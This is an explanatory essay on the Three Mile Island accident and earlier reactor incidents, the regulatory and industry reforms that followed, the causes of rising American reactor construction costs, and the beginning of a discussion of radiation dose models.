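On March 22, 1975, when the NRC was two months old, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were checking for air leaks by holding a lighted candle near the openings where electrical cables passed through a wall. A draft pulled the flame into the foam that sealed one of the openings. The foam was highly flammable and did not meet the design standard. Workers needed about seven hours to put out the fire, which destroyed some 2,000 cables and disabled all the emergency cooling at one reactor and part of it at another. Both reactors shut down safely, other pumps kept the cores covered with water, and no radiation escaped.

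In response to the accident, the NRC began work on new rules for protection against fire, which had nearly disabled two reactors. But the agency concentrated on design, materials and equipment, although people had caused much of the trouble, starting with the candle. The plant's staff had little training in fighting fires, the county sheriff did not hear about the fire until it was over, and some state agencies had no copy of the emergency plan. According to Walker, the NRC knew about these failings but did not treat them as problems that other plants might share.

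### The accident at Three Mile Island

Engineers had a much closer preview of the next accident on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After 22 minutes one of them realized what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so no damage followed.

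Safety experts at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the plant, drafted a warning to the owners of its other reactors, but the company never sent it. Around the same time, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, wrote a report on how a small leak could mislead operators about the amount of water in the core. Neither the company nor the NRC acted on it. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept pressing the issue and in early March 1979 took it to two of the agency's five commissioners. On March 29, the day after the Three Mile Island accident, one of them asked the staff for a report.

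At 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed, which blocked their flow. Pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, as one had at Davis-Besse. The operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel was off, but the light only showed whether current was flowing to open the valve.

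The emergency cooling system came on about two minutes into the accident and pumped in enough water to replace what was escaping. The operators had no gauge for the water in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. That level was rising because water was flowing through the tank and out of the open valve. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill up, so after four and a half minutes they shut off one emergency pump and turned the other down. More than an hour later they also stopped the main cooling pumps, which had begun to shake violently. A supervisor who had just arrived closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but by then more than a third of the cooling water had gone. About half the core melted, though investigators did not establish this until years later.

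The accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency system alone, but the containment held. The core contained an estimated 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, a dangerous radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid. Fewer than 20 curies escaped. A team from three federal agencies estimated that nobody off the site could have received more than 100 millirem, or 1 millisievert. Both units measure radiation dose weighted for harm, and this dose is about a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. The team expected about one additional cancer death among everyone living within 50 miles.

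Later research mostly supports that estimate. Evelyn Talbott and her colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found close to the expected number of cancers up to 1998. In 1997, a group at the University of North Carolina had reanalyzed other researchers' data and concluded that the accident did increase leukemia and lung cancer, but the original researchers rejected that conclusion.

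The public reaction was out of proportion to the radiation dose. Twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 theaters. One of its characters warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. After the accident, officials gave conflicting accounts of it, including a false alarm about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. On May 6 at least 65,000 people attended a rally in Washington, the country's largest demonstration yet against nuclear power.

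Before the accident, polls generally showed about 60 percent of Americans in favor of building more nuclear plants and 30 percent against. Afterward the two sides were about even. In *New York Times* and CBS polls, support fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979, while opposition rose from 21 to 41 percent. Approval of a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 percent. The accident may not explain all of this change, since the two polls were 21 months apart. In Harris polls taken closer together, in October 1978 and April 1979, support fell only from 57 to 52 percent. In a Gallup poll taken within two weeks of the accident, 65 percent still opposed closing all the reactors then in operation.

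### Had regulators prepared for the wrong accident?

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of 12 people, none of them known for strong views on nuclear power, under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, published in October 1979, criticized the NRC, Babcock and Wilcox, and the plant's owners. It concluded that the "basic problems are people-related" and that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes. Operators' training had been "shallow". More than 100 alarm lights had gone off with nothing to distinguish important faults from trivial ones, and an indicator that could have revealed the leak was behind the main control panels. The commission blamed these failures on a preoccupation with equipment that it found throughout the industry and the NRC.

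Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe because it was the most demanding case for the equipment. The core might overheat in seconds, so they reasoned that a cooling system that could handle a large break could easily handle a slow leak. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that this reasoning overlooked the operators. A large break happens so fast that machines must handle it automatically, but a small one develops slowly, and its outcome depends on what the operators do. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening for more than two hours.

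The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose reassuring estimates of deaths a review committee later questioned, had already pointed to this danger. It found that small leaks and routine malfunctions, combined with equipment failures and human error, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large pipe breaks did. By 1979, the NRC had not reorganized its work around this finding.

The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so the chance that one of them would have melted by then was

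400 × 1/20,000 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

One meltdown does not refute the estimate, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But if the true chance of a meltdown was 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, the probability of at least one in that time was about 33 percent. Someone who considered the two figures equally plausible before the accident should then have considered the higher one about 17 times as likely.

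The excessive focus on large breaks went back to the 1960s, before there was a national movement against nuclear power, so public dread did not cause it. But public pressure may have reinforced it, because the long fight over emergency cooling was mainly about large breaks. The critics had correctly warned that human error could defeat good equipment. But some of them had also claimed that a meltdown would inevitably breach the containment and release large amounts of dangerous radiation, which did not happen at Three Mile Island.

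### What changed after the accident

The NRC stopped issuing construction permits and operating licenses while it worked out what to change, because the Three Mile Island accident had exposed serious weaknesses in operators' training. Critics wanted a longer halt, and the Kemeny Commission came close to recommending one for construction permits. In December 1979 Carter supported the NRC's pause but asked the agency to end it within six months. Politics influenced his response more than it influenced the pause, because his advisers worried that a rival for the 1980 Democratic nomination would exploit opposition to nuclear power.

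The technical changes came mostly from people who had investigated the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report (NUREG-0585)* (1979) proposed changes in plant design, operations and the regulatory process. Like the Kemeny Commission, the task force thought regulators and the industry had paid far too little attention to the people who ran reactors. The main remedies the NRC adopted or its task force recommended closely match what had gone wrong.

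| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A panel light did not show whether the relief valve was really closed | Instruments showing the valve's actual position |
| Operators could not see how much water was in the core | Instruments showing the water level directly |
| Training covered mainly routine tasks and minor faults | Stricter licensing of senior operators and more practice on simulators |
| Nobody acted on the warning from Davis-Besse | A new NRC office to analyze problems at operating plants |
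| The NRC could not get reliable information from the site | A dedicated telephone line from every plant and more resident inspectors |
| The overheated core produced hydrogen, which can explode | Better control of hydrogen after an accident |
| The state and the NRC had made poor plans for an evacuation | Emergency plans covering direct exposure within about 10 miles and contaminated food within about 50 |

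These remedies were well aimed, since most of them would have interrupted the accident or made it easier to manage. Even protesters who wanted to close every plant had little reason to object to them. Political pressure contributed most to the emergency planning rule, because members of Congress had criticized the NRC for neglecting such planning. From August 1980, a new plant needed a satisfactory emergency plan before it could operate. This rule was also the hardest to apply, because the NRC could not force a state or county to write a plan, so local officials could block a plant by refusing to cooperate.

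Congress itself made few changes. The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but leading members of Congress did not support the idea. Carter proposed giving the chairman more power instead.

### Inspection by other operators

The companies that ran reactors also responded quickly. Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives had formed a joint committee because they realized that a serious accident at one plant could ruin every company. In January 1980 the companies opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million a year and plans to hire 200 professionals.

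INPO sets standards, inspects plants and rates them. Its early inspections found that top managers often did not know about safety problems at their own plants. A poor rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of the heads of other utilities, whose businesses depended on how well the plant was run. One scholar called this "management by embarrassment". The companies also wanted to keep the NRC from telling them how to manage their plants.

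INPO could be forceful. In 1987 investigators discovered that operators and supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC used its legal power to shut the plant down for two years. INPO, which could speak for every other company that the scandal threatened, pressed the owner's board until it replaced the company's chief executive.

### Did reactors become safer?

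Walker reports that emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' radiation exposure all fell consistently after the mid-1980s. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns at American reactors in 1985 and about 52 in 2007. Each sudden shutdown stresses the equipment and gives operators a chance to make a mistake, though it is not itself an accident. Plants also became more reliable, producing about 70 percent of their maximum output in the late 1980s, up from 50 to 60 percent in the 1970s.

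Some of this improvement would have come anyway. New plants break down often. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had shut down suddenly at least 20 times in the year after it received its license, which was not unusual. Most American plants were young in 1979, and their owners fixed the early faults as the plants aged. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

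The frequency of core damage is what matters most, and it is much harder to measure. No American power reactor has suffered a meltdown since 1979, in very roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. That record would be unlikely if the yearly chance were above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor, but it can't show that the chance is anywhere near the 1 in 20,000 of the Reactor Safety Study. It is also weak evidence of improvement. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance that the only meltdown would fall within the first 400 or so of about 4,900 reactor-years would be

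400 / 4,900 = 0.08, or about 1 in 12.

That is suggestive, but a scientist would usually want longer odds before ruling out luck. Engineers therefore also study accident precursors, events like the one at Davis-Besse that could have led to a meltdown if something else had gone wrong. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* accepts that the accident rate has gradually fallen, but cites the Union of Concerned Scientists' count of ten "near misses" at American plants in 2015, which the group defined as problems that may make a meltdown at least ten times more likely. A count for a single year can't show a trend, and ten times a very small risk may still be small, but the count does show that precursors were still occurring 36 years after Three Mile Island.

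The New Atlantis also argues that reactors stay safe only because people keep spending money and attention on them. The Diablo Canyon plant in California has a reputation for excellent safety management, but needs more than seven times as many employees and consultants as a fossil fuel plant of similar output. If this argument is right, the improvement after 1979 could disappear once companies or regulators grow complacent.

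### How much did the government's response help?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have studied Three Mile Island as a possible model for a *warning shot*, an accident that shows a danger publicly without being a catastrophe. One discouraging reading is that such an accident can quickly turn the public against a technology, but the laws and official reforms that follow do little good. On this view, the NRC often failed to inspect plants even after its reforms, and when it did, it lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing. INPO achieved more because its staff came from the industry and understood reactors better.

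This is a fair criticism of Congress, which passed no major safety reform in response to the accident. It is less convincing about the NRC, because regulatory changes to training, instruments and the reporting of precursors addressed the accident's actual causes. Some of the evidence that the agency was incompetent also comes from the first few years after the accident, before the reforms had much time to work.

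The industry's efforts are also hard to separate from the government's. Utilities set up INPO partly because they feared stricter regulation, and INPO's pressure at Peach Bottom followed an NRC shutdown. Both organizations began their main reforms at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the fall in emergency shutdowns which of them deserves more credit. A country where only the industry or only the government had acted would make a better test.

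### What public pressure added

The accident would have given the nuclear industry strong reasons to change even without public fear. The reactor, which had cost about $700 million to build, never ran again, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion more. The investigators would have found the stuck valve and the misleading light even without the protests in Washington.

But engineers had known about the same valve and the same mistake since 1977, and that knowledge had led to nothing. Public alarm made such neglect much harder to repeat. It probably explains why the president created an independent commission within two weeks, and why executives who had left safety to their engineers began to take an interest in it. It is reasonable to credit the public with some of the speed and thoroughness of the reforms, though their content came from people who understood what had happened.

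The results were worse when public fear determined which issue got attention. In early 1980 the NRC wanted to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor's containment so that workers could enter safely. The expected doses were trivial, but at a meeting in Middletown, near the plant, about 500 people packed a fire hall and some called NRC staff liars and murderers. Governor Richard Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for a second opinion. It agreed that the gas posed no serious radiation hazard, though it expected the release to cause stress. The NRC went ahead that summer, and the protests subsided. Thornburgh's request was sensible, because people who distrusted the NRC had more reason to believe a well-known critic of nuclear power.

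The dispute over the undamaged reactor next door lasted much longer. It was already shut down for refueling when the accident happened, and the NRC kept it closed for more than six years. In 1982 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to study how a restart would affect the mental health of people living nearby, but the Supreme Court overturned that order the following year. Studying residents' stress could not have made the reactor safer, but the public had good reason to distrust the company. Two of its shift supervisors had cheated on their licensing exams in 1981, and the company later admitted in court that it had falsified leak tests at the damaged reactor before the accident. By the time the undamaged reactor restarted in October 1985, the owner had replaced the executives most responsible for these failures.

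## Did regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Adjusted for inflation, American reactors begun in the mid-1970s cost almost four times as much to build as those begun in the mid-1960s. Regulation was a major cause, but researchers have not fully separated its effect from those of poor management, changing designs and weak demand for electricity. Public dread can explain only part of the increase due to regulation, because many of the rules had other origins.

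### How much costs rose

Studies of reactor costs usually compare the *overnight cost*, which excludes interest during construction, as if the plant were built all at once. The federal Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 American plants. The table shows average overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars.

| Construction began | Plants | Utilities' estimate at the start | Actual cost | Months to build |
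|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 112 |

The averages for the later years are probably too low. Eight of those plants were only about 90 percent complete, and the sample leaves out plants due to open after 1986, which must include some of the slowest projects.

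Including interest and price rises during construction, the cost rose from about $700 to about $3,100 per kilowatt. Overnight cost, which excludes both, made up three-quarters of the increase. Builders were using far more labor, material and equipment for each kilowatt. Some accounts give a steeper rise. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts it at ninefold in ten years, which probably reflects the most expensive plants rather than the average one.

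### The case against the regulators

In 1971 the AEC had 21 "regulatory guides", which described acceptable ways to design and build a plant. By 1978 its successor, the NRC, had 143. Builders strengthened structures against earthquakes, put barriers between main and backup equipment, and tested components under harsher conditions. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, estimated that the changes of the 1970s doubled the labor, materials and equipment needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work. The industry had an interest in blaming the government, but a 1980 study that the Institute for Progress cites also found that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

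Critics call this process *regulatory ratcheting* because regulators keep adding requirements after events and seldom remove them. Officials who fear blame for an accident have little reason to remove a requirement.

Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, argues in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024) that costs rose in two jumps. He dates the first to the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, after which the Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its licensing rules. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. The second jump followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction at the time of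 the accident and opened later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The 2.8 figure overstates the effect of the accident. Suppose two plants enter construction in 1971, and one takes seven years while the other takes twelve because its managers are incompetent. The first opens before the accident and the second after it, so the comparison counts the cost of bad management as an effect of Three Mile Island. Costs were also rising before the accident, by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that entered construction from 1967 on and opened before it, according to the Cato Institute. The safety changes that followed the accident added an estimated 10 percent to a new plant's labor cost and 15 percent to its materials cost, according to the Institute for Progress, which is far too little to nearly triple the total.

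Spending on changes to operating plants shows a similar pattern. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* estimates that later alterations to early reactors cost, on average, about 28 percent of the reactors' capital cost. Only 12 percent of that money went on changes related to Three Mile Island. Other regulation accounted for 50 percent, and utilities chose to spend the other 38 percent to make their plants run better.

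For a half-built plant, however, the timing of a new rule could matter more than its content. A utility could start building with only a basic safety analysis and apply for an operating license once the plant was complete, so new rules often came during construction. If engineers know in advance that a pipe must pass through a steel beam, the factory can make the beam with a hole in it. If they learn this after the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to redesign the whole piping system while other crews wait. Adding the pipe late makes the reactor no safer than including it in the original plan would have, so in the test for a worthwhile rule, p × L × r > C, the delay raises C and leaves r unchanged.

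Paperwork added to these delays. When two components got in each other's way at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before moving either one. This happened thousands of times. Reactors use the same reinforcing steel as other construction projects, but someone has to document where every piece came from. By one estimate, quality control accounts for 23 percent of the cost of nuclear concrete and 41 percent of the cost of nuclear structural steel.

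Nordhaus argues that the largest cost of regulation is now built into reactor designs. The EPR, a recent French design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. Faster licensing would not reduce the amount of material needed. But some of the extra equipment may be worth its price, which can't be judged from the amount of steel alone.

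### Splitting a cost increase among its causes

The most detailed attempt to identify the causes is by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They began with the overnight costs of 107 American plants and calculated a *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time the industry's total capacity doubles. If cost follows the curve

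C = a × x^(−b)

where x is total capacity and a is a constant, each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Official guidelines for new reactors commonly assume about 6 percent. At that rate, a plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt would cost $940 after one doubling and $884 after two. Eash-Gates and colleagues found a rate of −115 percent, so the same plant would cost $2,150 after one doubling and about $4,600 after two.

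Experience did not necessarily cause the increase, since rules and reactor sizes were also changing as the industry grew. The researchers checked whether particular designs had become cheaper even though the average cost rose. Costs increased for all four standard designs that American utilities built in large numbers, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then compared the 1976 and 1987 costs of one common type of plant, divided into 61 accounts such as the turbine, the fuel building and field supervision. An account's share of the total increase is simply the change in that account divided by the change in the whole:

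(c₂ − c₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, including engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Little of the increase came from the reactor hardware.

The accounts behind that 72 percent show what the money bought but not why those things were needed, so the figure neither measures the cost of regulation nor proves that regulation was unimportant. The engineers who compiled the figures for the Department of Energy blamed the spread of safety rules, constant redesign, rigid quality control, managers' preoccupation with inspections and the low morale that resulted. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers attributed most of the increase to work done to meet "accountability type requirements",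 such as reviews, inspections and tests. This is informed testimony, but the accounts alone cannot confirm it.

To get closer to the reasons, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the containment building. Their method splits a change in cost among the quantities that determine it. An invented wall shows how this works. The labor cost of pouring it is

volume of concrete × hourly wage / volume poured per hour

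| | Before | After | Effect on cost | Logarithm | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,000 m³ | 1,500 m³ | × 1.5 | 0.405 | $33,700 |
| Wage | $20 an hour | $25 an hour | × 1.25 | 0.223 | $18,600 |
| Speed | 0.5 m³ an hour | 0.25 m³ an hour | × 2 | 0.693 | $57,700 |
| Labor cost | $40,000 | $150,000 | × 3.75 | 1.322 | $110,000 |

The three effects multiply, so subtraction cannot separate them. Slower work, for example, adds more to the cost when the wall is thicker and the wage is higher. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the $110,000 is proportional to its logarithm. The share for slower work is 0.693/1.322, or 52 percent. For a building with several components, the researchers did this for each component and added the results.

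The arithmetic doesn't explain why the workers slowed down. If an engineer attributes half of the slowdown in the invented wall to safety inspections, inspections account for 26 percent of the increase, and if the engineer attributes all of it to them, they account for 52 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues judged the causes from patents, technical papers and their knowledge of construction. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the rise in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to interference by safety staff and inspectors on the site, and another 30 percent to research and development. Most of the rest went to a category called "worsening despite doing", which covers declines in workers' performance that no rule directly required.

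The first of these figures applies only to the containment, but some writers have applied it to whole plants. The Institute for Progress, for instance, wrote that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988 in a sample of plants. The containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and 30 percent of that is about 1 percent of the plant's cost. The estimate also covers a different period. About 80 percent of the rise in containment costs came after 1987, when American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and much of it reflects a single new design, the Westinghouse AP1000, whose steel shell is five times as thick as the old one. The university's announcement in MIT News was more careful and described safety regulation as only one of numerous factors.

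The containment is still a useful case, because other large concrete structures pose similar construction problems, and structures and site work make up 30 to 50 percent of a plant's cost. But the other 70 percent was not necessarily free of regulatory influence. The research category includes the quality-control programs that companies set up to satisfy the NRC, as well as the AP1000's thicker shell, which is part of a cooling system designed to work without operators in an emergency. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledged that low morale and other causes of declining performance may have been indirectly linked to safety rules.

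The timing of the slowdown also suggests that regulation contributed. Between 1976 and 1987, the hourly output of workers building containment structures fell by 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. Productivity was declining throughout American construction, but it fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. It dropped steeply there between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

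### Management, designs and demand

Some companies controlled costs much better than others under the same regulator. The Energy Information Administration found that plants cost about 35 percent less when the utility managed construction itself instead of hiring an outside firm. Only these utilities lowered their costs as they gained experience. They may have been more capable to begin with, so other companies might not have saved as much by managing construction themselves. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, yet it took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

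Forsyth and colleagues modeled the difference between a well-run plant and a typical one that opened in 1987. The well-run plant had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. In the model, designers and managers account for 41 percent of the cost gap, including interest, construction subcontractors for 26 percent, the regulator for 22 percent and equipment suppliers for 11 percent. These shares depend heavily on assumptions about how competent each party was. Both plants also had to meet the rules of 1987, so the gap excludes any cost those rules added to every plant. The model helps explain why some plants cost more than others in the same year, but not why the cheapest plants of 1987 cost so much more than those of 1970.

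Poor management and regulation can also look identical in the data. In a 1980 survey, craft workers at nuclear sites said they lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and waiting for other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. Materials can be missing because managers planned badly, or because regulators' changes to the drawings made it hard to have the right parts ready.

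The Energy Information Administration also had trouble isolating the effect of regulation in its statistical analysis. With other factors held constant, overnight costs rose about 9 percent for each year that construction started later, which doubles the cost over eight years. The agency used the start date as a proxy for the rules in force because every measure of regulation it tried rose almost in step with time. The estimate would therefore include the effect of anything else that changed steadily, and growing experience may have hidden some of the cost of the rules. Plants that took 1 percent longer to build also had overnight costs 1.2 percent higher. Longer projects ran into more rule changes, but they also had more idle workers and lower morale, and the agency could not tell how much each contributed.

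The industry's own choice of larger reactors also raised costs. Utilities expected bigger plants to be cheaper per kilowatt, and a plant 25 percent larger would have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But it took 18 percent longer, and the delay was associated with a 22 percent increase in cost. The larger plant therefore cost about 7 percent more per kilowatt (0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07).

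Critics of the industry, and some of its supporters, also blame the lack of a standard design. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), points out that four American suppliers produced dozens of designs, so builders could carry over little of what they learned. Nordhaus replies that most of the reactors were variations on two basic types. Costs rose even within standard designs, which partly supports Nordhaus, though plants with the same reactor often differed in the rest of their layout. Changing rules made true copies harder to build, so regulation and the lack of a standard design overlap as explanations as well.

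Weak demand and cheap gas explain a different part of the industry's decline. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, by the pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), argues that both may have mattered as much as regulation, though ranking the three is hard. In 1970 a nuclear executive expected gas to run out eventually, but it did not, and gas plants are cheap to build. After the 2008 financial crisis, electricity generation in the United States stopped growing, which undercut plans for new reactors even before Fukushima. Demand mattered in France too, where reactors were running at only 61 percent of capacity in 1988, so there was little reason to build more.

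Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, noted that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. They agreed that the accident raised costs through new requirements and longer construction, but thought the industry was already in serious trouble. Falling demand for electricity affects whether utilities order reactors, and it could also raise construction costs indirectly. A utility that no longer needs a plant soon has a reason to slow the work, but it must keep paying supervisors in the meantime. Fewer orders also leave fewer chances to reduce costs by repeating a design.

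### Strict rules or changing rules?

Reactor costs have not risen steeply everywhere, which suggests that safety requirements do not inevitably make reactors more expensive. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they halved by the early 2000s and have remained fairly stable since.

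France's state utility built its reactors in series. Its chief executive later said that when an engineer had a clever idea during construction, the response was "put it on file, this will be for the next series". The 34 reactors of the first large series typically took 65 to 90 months each, and their costs rose only modestly until the utility moved to bigger and more complex models. Koomey and colleagues pointed out that the official audit behind the published figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs, so the true increase may have been larger.

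South Korea chose a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while two begun in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt. Later, larger ones cost up to $2,061. These figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody has audited them independently. A scandal in 2012 over the certification of parts delayed several plants, and it suggests that builders may not always have met the written standards.

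China provides the best evidence that a country can add safety features without a large increase in cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it adopted more advanced safety systems, yet costs stayed roughly level and most reactors still took five to six years to build. Liu and colleagues credit stable regulation, but they give more credit to Chinese suppliers, whose pumps and tubes could cost half as much as imports. State-owned builders also had cheap loans, guaranteed electricity prices and steady orders. The United States had none of these advantages to the same degree, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of stable rules. Independent checks of Chinese costs are scarce, and differences in exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries imprecise.

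The US Navy is a useful test because it builds reactors in America and is very strict about safety. It has built more than 500 reactor cores and used one reactor model in 98 submarines. For its Virginia class of submarines, it settled the requirements early and had finished half the design when construction began, compared with a tenth for the previous class. The cost per submarine fell from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion in 2004 dollars. But nuclear ships have always cost more than conventional ones, about 1.5 times as much according to a 1961 Navy study. A military program, unlike a utility, also has only one customer and no competition from gas.

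These cases suggest that strict rules make reactors expensive from the start, while changes during construction make costs rise and harder to predict. The American increase seems to have come more from changes than from strictness, since the basic task of cooling and containing a reactor was the same in 1967 and 1977. But stricter rules and new rules often came together, so their effects are easier to separate in France or the Navy than in the American data.

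Setting the rules in advance does not help if the design is not ready. In the 1990s the NRC began to offer a single license for building and operating a plant, based on a complete design. The two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia used this system, but parts of the design were hard to build, and each deviation from the approved plan needed further approval. In 2009 the NRC also required the containment to withstand an aircraft impact, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval. The reactors cost about $35 billion. Pielke, drawing on a Department of Energy report, attributes the overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, inadequate engineering before construction and a workforce that had not built a reactor in 30 years.

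### How much of the increase was due to dread?

Even a precise figure for regulation would not show what public fear cost. The share of the increase due to dread, acting through regulation, is

a × b

where a is the share of the increase that regulation caused, and b is the share of that regulatory cost that builders would have escaped if the public had not dreaded nuclear power. The studies above give rough ideas of a. No one has measured b.

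The history of the rules suggests that b was well below 1. Engineers' warnings, laboratory tests and the Browns Ferry fire prompted several of the most important ones. Early designers overlooked earthquakes and tornadoes until utilities proposed plants in places where both were obvious risks. Professional engineering societies issued nuclear standards even faster than the government did, though often because they expected the government to act.

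Public opinion also changed too late to explain the early increase in costs. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, most Americans still favored more nuclear plants, yet costs had already nearly tripled among reactors completed by then. A determined minority had slowed projects through hearings and lawsuits. After the accident, wider alarm put pressure on the NRC to act quickly, which meant imposing changes on plants that were already half built.

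The 1980 study's figure of 176 percent is nearly two-thirds of the 277 percent increase in the Energy Information Administration's averages between plants begun in 1966–67 and in 1974–75, although the two may not have measured costs in the same way. If dread was responsible for half of the 176 percent, which seems generous given where the rules came from, it caused about a third of the total increase. If it was responsible for a quarter, it caused about a sixth. Both results depend on a guess about dread's share, but even the higher one makes it hard to blame public fear for most of the rise in construction costs.

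Overnight cost leaves out the most expensive possible effect of public fear, which was keeping a plant closed. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island was complete when local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. Its owner had paid for the entire reactor, but it never entered commercial service. A former NRC project manager for the plant, commenting on Pielke's essay, recalled that it never ran above 5 percent of full power, and then only for two days.

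## Were radiation rules out of proportion to the harm?

Most of the rules that raised construction costs concerned accidents. Other rules limit the small doses of radiation that workers and neighbors receive when a plant is running normally, and critics regard these as the clearest example of rules based on fear rather than evidence. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the science behind them. By the standard estimate, receiving the maximum dose allowed for the public every year for 70 years raises a person's chance of dying from cancer from about 20 percent to 20.35 percent. An increase that small is extremely hard to detect, so the dispute is largely about how to regulate a risk that is small and may not exist.

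### From dose to risk

Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and gamma rays, has enough energy to damage DNA. Scientists measure the absorbed dose, the energy taken up by each kilogram of tissue, in grays. The rem and the sievert (100 rem) also adjust for how damaging the type of radiation is and how sensitive the exposed organs are. For gamma rays, 1 gray to the whole body counts as 1 sievert.

A very large dose of radiation kills enough cells to cause burns or radiation sickness, which do not occur below a certain threshold. A larger dose also makes cancer more likely, though not more severe, and scientists disagree about whether any dose is too small to cause it. Under the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), every dose carries some risk, and the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Rival models also treat large doses as dangerous but differ on the effects of small ones. In the table, D is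 the dose, T is a threshold, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from data.

| Model | Extra cancer risk from dose D |
|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | b × D |
| Linear-quadratic | a × D + c × D², so small doses do less harm per rem than large ones |
| Threshold | Zero up to T, then b × (D − T) |
| Hormesis | Below zero for small doses, which protect against cancer, and above zero for large ones |

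Hormesis is the idea that a little radiation helps the body, perhaps by stimulating its repair systems. Many scientists who accept LNT also think that cells repair some of the damage from doses that are small or delivered slowly, so they use a lower value of b for those doses. The line is then less steep, but risk still reaches zero only at zero dose.

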